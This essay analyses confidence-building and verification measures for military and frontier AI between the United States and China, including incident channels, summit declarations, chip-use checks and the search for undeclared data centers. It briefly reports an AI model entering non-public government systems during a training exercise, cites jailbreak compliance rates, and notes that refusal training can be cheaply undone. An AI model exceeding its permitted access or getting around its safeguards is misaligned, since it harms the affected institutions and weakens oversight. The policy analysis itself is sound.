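Political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, with Casey Mahoney, proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in 2020. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former US defense official, developed the idea the next year in *AI and International Stability*. They were more concerned with preventing wars that nobody wants than with exposing aggressors. Such a war could start if an autonomous vessel misread a situation and fired.

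In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports the workshop's suggestions, which include hotlines, incident sharing, published model documentation, joint exercises and shared tests. It illustrates the danger of relying on automated systems with the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's automated air-defense system first identified the plane as military. An officer on a nearby ship correctly thought it was civilian but trusted the system over their own judgment. If a more autonomous system made such a mistake, the other side would have even more trouble telling whether the attack was deliberate.

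The proposals differ in how much they could tell a rival.

| Measure | What it reveals | What it costs | Would a hostile state accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | A government's own account of an incident | Little, apart from embarrassing admissions | Yes, since it can lie or not answer |
| Notice of tests | When and where a system will operate | Rivals get time to position ships and sensors | Often, if it can keep its most sensitive tests secret |
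| Shared testing standards | How a military checks its systems | Detailed results could expose weaknesses | Yes on paper, but less readily if outsiders run the tests |
| Marking of autonomous systems | Which vehicles operate without direct human control | An enemy learns which ones to deceive | Yes in peacetime, since it can remove or fake the marks |

Hotlines have a long history. Security and Human Rights Monitor (2024) cites the nuclear risk reduction centers that the superpowers set up in 1987 and the line that Russian and American forces used over Syria from 2015. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States found a Chinese balloon over its territory in February 2023, the Chinese military declined a call from the US defense secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite researchers who thought Chinese officers saw such channels as a disadvantage, or feared blame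 for a mistake. Either explanation is compatible with China having no plan to attack, so the refusal was poor evidence of such a plan.

Sharing incidents could reveal more, because a state would have to admit failures that others hadn't noticed. The workshop left open what would count as an incident and how to check that reports were accurate. A hostile state would probably report only failures that others had already seen.

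Advance notice of missile tests has worked between adversaries. Under a 1988 agreement, Moscow and Washington notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep doing so, a year into its war in Ukraine and just after suspending its last remaining nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Even a hostile state doesn't want a rival to mistake a test for a nuclear attack. The same interest could lead it to announce a sea trial of armed autonomous boats, but not a test in a simulator, which nobody outside could mistake for an attack.

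Shared testing standards offer the best chance of learning about intent, if they involve more than published documentation. Shoker and colleagues note that states may exaggerate or understate what their models can do, and that outsiders struggle to check what states publish. They suggest backing documentation with collaborative red teaming, in which experts attack a system together to find its faults. They also note that safety research is partly separate from capabilities research, so rivals can share some safety research without revealing how to make models more capable. To separate the two for a particular weapon, rivals might need something like the Joint Verification Experiment, starting with a system that neither side considers secret.

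### Declarations and summits

The main diplomatic texts require much less. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. Those states commit to reviewing the legality of military AI, testing it throughout its life and being able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration isn't binding and gives nobody inspection rights, so a state with hidden aims could endorse it at almost no risk. China and Russia didn't endorse it, but that is weak evidence of their plans for AI, since each had political reasons to avoid an American initiative.

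Support for the international summits on military AI has shifted in ways that are hard to read as changes of intent.

- At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action.
- In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint. The United States was among them, but China wasn't.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and both the United States and China stayed out.

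Whether a country signs is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. China did not sign in 2024 and the United States did not in 2026, but the simpler explanations are rivalry over who writes the rules and a change of government in Washington. The two countries' talks with each other about AI are more specific, but they have also produced few written commitments.

### Can anyone inspect software?

The usual objection to all these measures is that inspectors can count tanks but not software. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 US-Soviet treaty, under which inspectors could identify the banned type from a neutron reading. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz think research into models' inner workings is still too immature to settle a dispute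 between experts, let alone between governments.

Even after a weapon has been used, outsiders may not know how autonomous it was. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon, and experts argued over whether it had acted on its own. Examining the airframe couldn't settle the question, because the same drone can fly with or without human control. A software update can also change a whole fleet's behavior overnight, long after an inspection.

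Defenders of confidence-building measures reply that states can observe conduct, procedures and incidents even when they can't inspect code. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent. It barred captains from simulating attacks on each other's vessels and required the two navies to meet every year to review complaints, but it didn't limit the size of either fleet. A similar agreement could require autonomous boats to keep their distance from foreign warships. Any ship with radar could detect a violation, whatever software the boat was running.

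The reply works well for accidents but less well for intent, because a state that plans to attack can program its drones to behave impeccably until it does. Procedures have the same weakness, since a military can show visitors a careful approval process and then skip it in wartime.

An attack with autonomous weapons would still require physical preparation. Someone has to build the drones, move them within range and supply the people who launch and repair them. The Vienna Document could help reveal these preparations, but its notification thresholds are based on troops, tanks, armored vehicles and artillery. A unit of 5,000 soldiers with 50,000 attack drones could exercise next to a border without reaching any of these thresholds. Adding one for drones would be useful and wouldn't require anyone to read their code.

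## The United States and China on frontier AI

The United States and China each fear what the other could do with the AI models it trains in its data centers. A rule about drone exercises would reveal nothing about those models. By early December 2026, the two countries had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but nothing they had published gave either side a right to inspect anything.

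### What the two governments have put in writing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither government gave up much by agreeing. The United States had already made human control its policy in 2022, and even a leader planning a war doesn't want a machine to start it. Neither side gained any way to check what software the other connects to its missiles, so a state with hidden aims could have agreed as readily as a benign one.

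On September 20, 2026, the Trump administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described that month's talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

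Xi then visited Washington. On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published a fact sheet late that night, and China published its own list of outcomes the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to both documents, the two countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange planned for November, and will set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

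The two texts differ on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows the weakness of recording an understanding in two separate summaries. Neither summary defines an incident, and a disagreement over what counts as one would matter much more.

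EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The danger is realistic, since in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for medical statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The published terms don't establish whether the United States would have to alert China if a model did the same to a Chinese ministry.

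### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent gave a speech in New York, and the Treasury released the prepared text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in the speech he said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models. This published statement gives only one side's expectation, so it is weaker than a joint commitment.

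Trump and Xi met on November 19. The most striking result exists only in spoken form. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Bessent's account from a television interview the next day, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in *any* military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in *major* military actions.
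- Nobody should *launch* a major military operation without a human being involved.

If a general ordered an offensive and then let drones choose their own targets for a week, this would satisfy the third version and violate the first. It might or might not satisfy the second. A written agreement would have required choosing one of the three.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", a proposal about AI in general. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasized Trump's warning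 that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that more than a week later neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

The agreement Bessent described may be real even though China hasn't confirmed it, since officials often leave things that leaders agreed on in person out of their summaries. But outsiders can't hold either state to terms they can't read, so breaking those terms would do little damage to either state's reputation.

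### What each side can already see

The United States and China learn more about each other's AI from companies than from diplomacy, and Chinese companies are in some ways more open than American ones. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, DeepSeek disclosed more about its computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so foreign governments can test the models without asking. This openness covers only what companies choose to release, and it also has a commercial and political purpose. Roytburg reports that Beijing is using open models to court other countries.

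DeepSeek's best-known disclosure shows how a rival can misread a true figure. In December 2024 the company reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The company noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many Americans took it as the full cost of the model, and some then accused DeepSeek of hiding chips. DeepSeek would have had trouble answering them, because a full inventory of its chips might have cleared it of exaggerating its efficiency but would also have revealed any chips obtained in breach of American export controls.

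Chinese institutions also test for the most severe dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and American models that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Chinese law also requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment that mostly covers forbidden content. Because that assessment is compulsory and the results go to the Chinese government, Washington can learn little from it about the companies' intentions.

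American officials use tests of Chinese models partly to argue for buying American ones. In September 2025, CAISI reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The Commerce Secretary presented the findings with a warning against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may well be right, but a Chinese official would have reason to see the report as trade policy. Bessent did something similar in an interview after Shenzhen, praising the military understanding while calling for an American lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

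Chinese observers may not separate American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. The US military's AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI make that view easier to defend. A secret American model could therefore alarm Beijing even if the US government had nothing to do with it.

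### Why a state seeking dominance will pay to look restrained

Patell and Guest consider what would happen if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way over any rival indefinitely. They doubt that this is possible, but a rival that believed it was coming and feared for its own survival might attack first. Patell and Guest use *restraint* to mean a policy of not using such power to destroy rivals. They argue that demonstrating restraint is in America's own interest, and compare it with Cold War decisions to design nuclear forces for stability even when that made them less able to win a war.

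Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a restrained government and 100 to an aggressive one, which would also keep its chance of dominance. If a gesture that averts the attack costs 9, both governments will make it. If it costs 11, only the aggressive one will. Expensive gestures, such as paying for years of inspections that couldn't find anything, therefore don't demonstrate restraint.

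A penalty for breaking a promise is better in principle, because a restrained government never expects to incur it. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 90, the value of dominance. A ruined reputation might be a penalty of 20, and most of that could disappear once the state no longer needed anyone's cooperation, since other countries punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They think some of the penalty would remain, because a government may prefer being admired to ruling by force, but probably not enough to deter cheating.

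Another problem is that a government's restraint may not outlast a change of leadership. Suppose a rival is certain that today's American government is restrained but sees a 30% chance that each of the next two elections will replace a restrained government with an aggressive one. The chance that restraint survives both elections is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The prospect of great power may also change the people already in office. Regular talks help a little because they give a rival fresh evidence, though diplomats can lie in every round.

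The paper also considers more ambitious options. The United States could put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. This would make dominance more expensive but still possible, and the assets might be worth less than dominance. It could also try to make dominance impossible by building models that refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo its training. A model without dangerous abilities might still speed up research that leads to a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. Chips that enforce limits on what they run might take several years to develop.

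### When modest reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest reply that a real rival would be much less certain than the one in this worst case. It would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain one, and that the United States would want to use it to destroy the rival. Doubt about any of these makes a preventive attack less attractive.

Suppose the rival would attack if it put the overall danger above 10%. If it were sure that such an advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of hostile intent was below 10%. Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that the United States will get it. The overall danger is then a fifth of the chance of hostile intent. A rival that puts the chance of hostile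 intent at 60% sees a danger of 12% and would attack, but lowering its estimate to just under 50% would prevent this. The reassurance also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

The argument is sound, but it depends on doubts about whether AI can give a country a decisive advantage. Progress in AI may remove those doubts, and openness could remove them sooner. If published test results convinced Beijing that decisive advantage was 80% likely to be possible, Washington would have to persuade it that the probability of hostile US intent was below 25%. Evidence about what a model can do is therefore reassuring only if it comes with evidence about how its owner will use it.

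### What the two countries could open

Patell and Guest, drawing on a 2025 study led by Mauricio Baker, divide verification into checking two claims. The first is that the AI systems a rival knows about obey the agreed rules. The second is that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. They cite another 2025 study, led by Ben Harack, on why negative claims like the second are so hard to verify.

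| Measure | What it would prove | Secrets it would expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centers | How much computing power the known sites have | Locations, chip stocks and suppliers | Could start now; satellites can check the largest sites |
| Checks on chip use | Whether those sites ran an undeclared training job | Training methods and model designs, unless the checks conceal them | Mostly unbuilt or untested |
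| Shared evaluation results | What a government is willing to report about its models | Abilities and weaknesses | Could start now |
| Reciprocal model tests | How a particular model behaves | The model's weights, and the questions that worry the tester | Possible for open models; early trials for closed ones |

Data centers are easiest to declare when a rival can already see them. For China, the sensitive information would be which chips are inside. The United States restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy, and it tightened those limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting. An honest inventory would show Washington where its export controls are failing and how well China's own chips are replacing American ones. A Chinese refusal to publish one would therefore be weak evidence of a dangerous project. American companies have a milder reason to refuse, since a list of their sites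 could help saboteurs choose targets.

Checks on chip use would go further. In a method the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer later hands over a record of the training run, and inspectors repeat short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints match. Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a secret job used 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000.

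Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A state that compromised the chips would still have to get past the other five. But when they wrote, most of the technology did not exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it, and a monitoring device that either China or the United States trusted might look like a spying device to companies in the other country.

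Sharing evaluation results requires no new equipment, which is probably why Bessent's agenda started with something close to it. But shared results prove little, because the government supplying them chooses the model and the test. Exchanging test methods is safer but proves even less, because a state can teach a rival how to run a test without running it on its own most dangerous model.

Reciprocal testing would let each country put its own questions to the other's models. Anyone can already do this with open Chinese models, but the strongest American models are closed, so China would gain access that the United States largely has already. The test would have to run on equipment that hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. Both sides would also need proof that the developer hadn't altered the model after the test.

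### The data center that nobody declared

A country could declare one data center with 100,000 chips, let inspectors confirm the declaration using every method above, and still have an undeclared site with 20,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 35% of that speed, the hidden site could complete about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than five times the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk.

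The inspectors' report on the declared site is true, but it is weak evidence about whether the country is hiding a model, because a government that meant to cheat would probably do so elsewhere. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the country has a secret project. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the project is at an undeclared site and a 10% chance that it is at the declared one, where inspectors would catch it 95% of the time.

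| Chance of finding an undeclared site | Belief in a secret project after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 7% |

If nobody looks for undeclared sites, even perfect inspection of the declared site leaves the observer's belief at 28%. Better chip monitoring at the declared site would mostly encourage a cheat to move to an undeclared one. The observer would do better to spend the money on searching the rest of the country.

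That search is difficult but not hopeless. A 2024 review of verification methods by Akash Wasil and colleagues included satellite sensing, energy monitoring, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers. A site with 20,000 chips might draw 28 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Many ordinary factories draw that much, so electricity records would narrow the search but would not be enough to identify the site.

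Inspectors could also keep a count of each country's chips, much as the IAEA did with South Africa's uranium. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. If a country has obtained 1,000,000 and its declared sites hold 940,000, it has to explain the other 60,000, some of which will have broken or been resold. But if inspectors know the original total only to within 5%, it could be off by 50,000 chips in either direction, enough to hide two undeclared sites like those in the example.

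Export controls make such accounts harder to keep because smugglers avoid leaving records. The hidden computing power can also be abroad. Washington's November restrictions extended to overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent chips, and a complete declaration would have to include rented computing power. American companies rent from cloud providers too, so China would need the same information about them.

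### Small steps and false confidence

One can support small reciprocal steps without believing that they reveal intent. An incident channel could prevent a war over an accident even between two hostile governments, provided they agree when to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These would let officials learn whom to call and whether the other side keeps minor promises. Patell and Guest similarly value diplomacy mainly as a way for states to negotiate and monitor more demanding commitments.

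The case against is that officials may treat an easy agreement as if it had solved the hard problem. Politicians have an incentive to encourage this. Bessent called the unwritten military understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. If governments put less effort into finding undeclared sites after a successful visit to a declared one, they can end up less safe than before the visit. In the example, if the chance of finding an undeclared site fell from 50% to 30%, the probability that officials should assign to a secret project after a clean report would rise from 16% to 21%. The greater danger is that officials wouldn't adjust their estimate at all, because the inspectors had found nothing.

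Small steps are probably still worth taking, since the two countries have almost no experience checking each other's AI and can't begin with the most intrusive measures. The risk of false confidence is a reason to choose steps that also improve the search for hidden sites. For example, a third country could set up a data center at a secret location and invite American and Chinese teams to find it using satellite images, electricity data and trade records. The exercise wouldn't expose either side's models. Repeating it with sites of different sizes would let both governments measure their chances of finding an undeclared data center, which they can now only guess.
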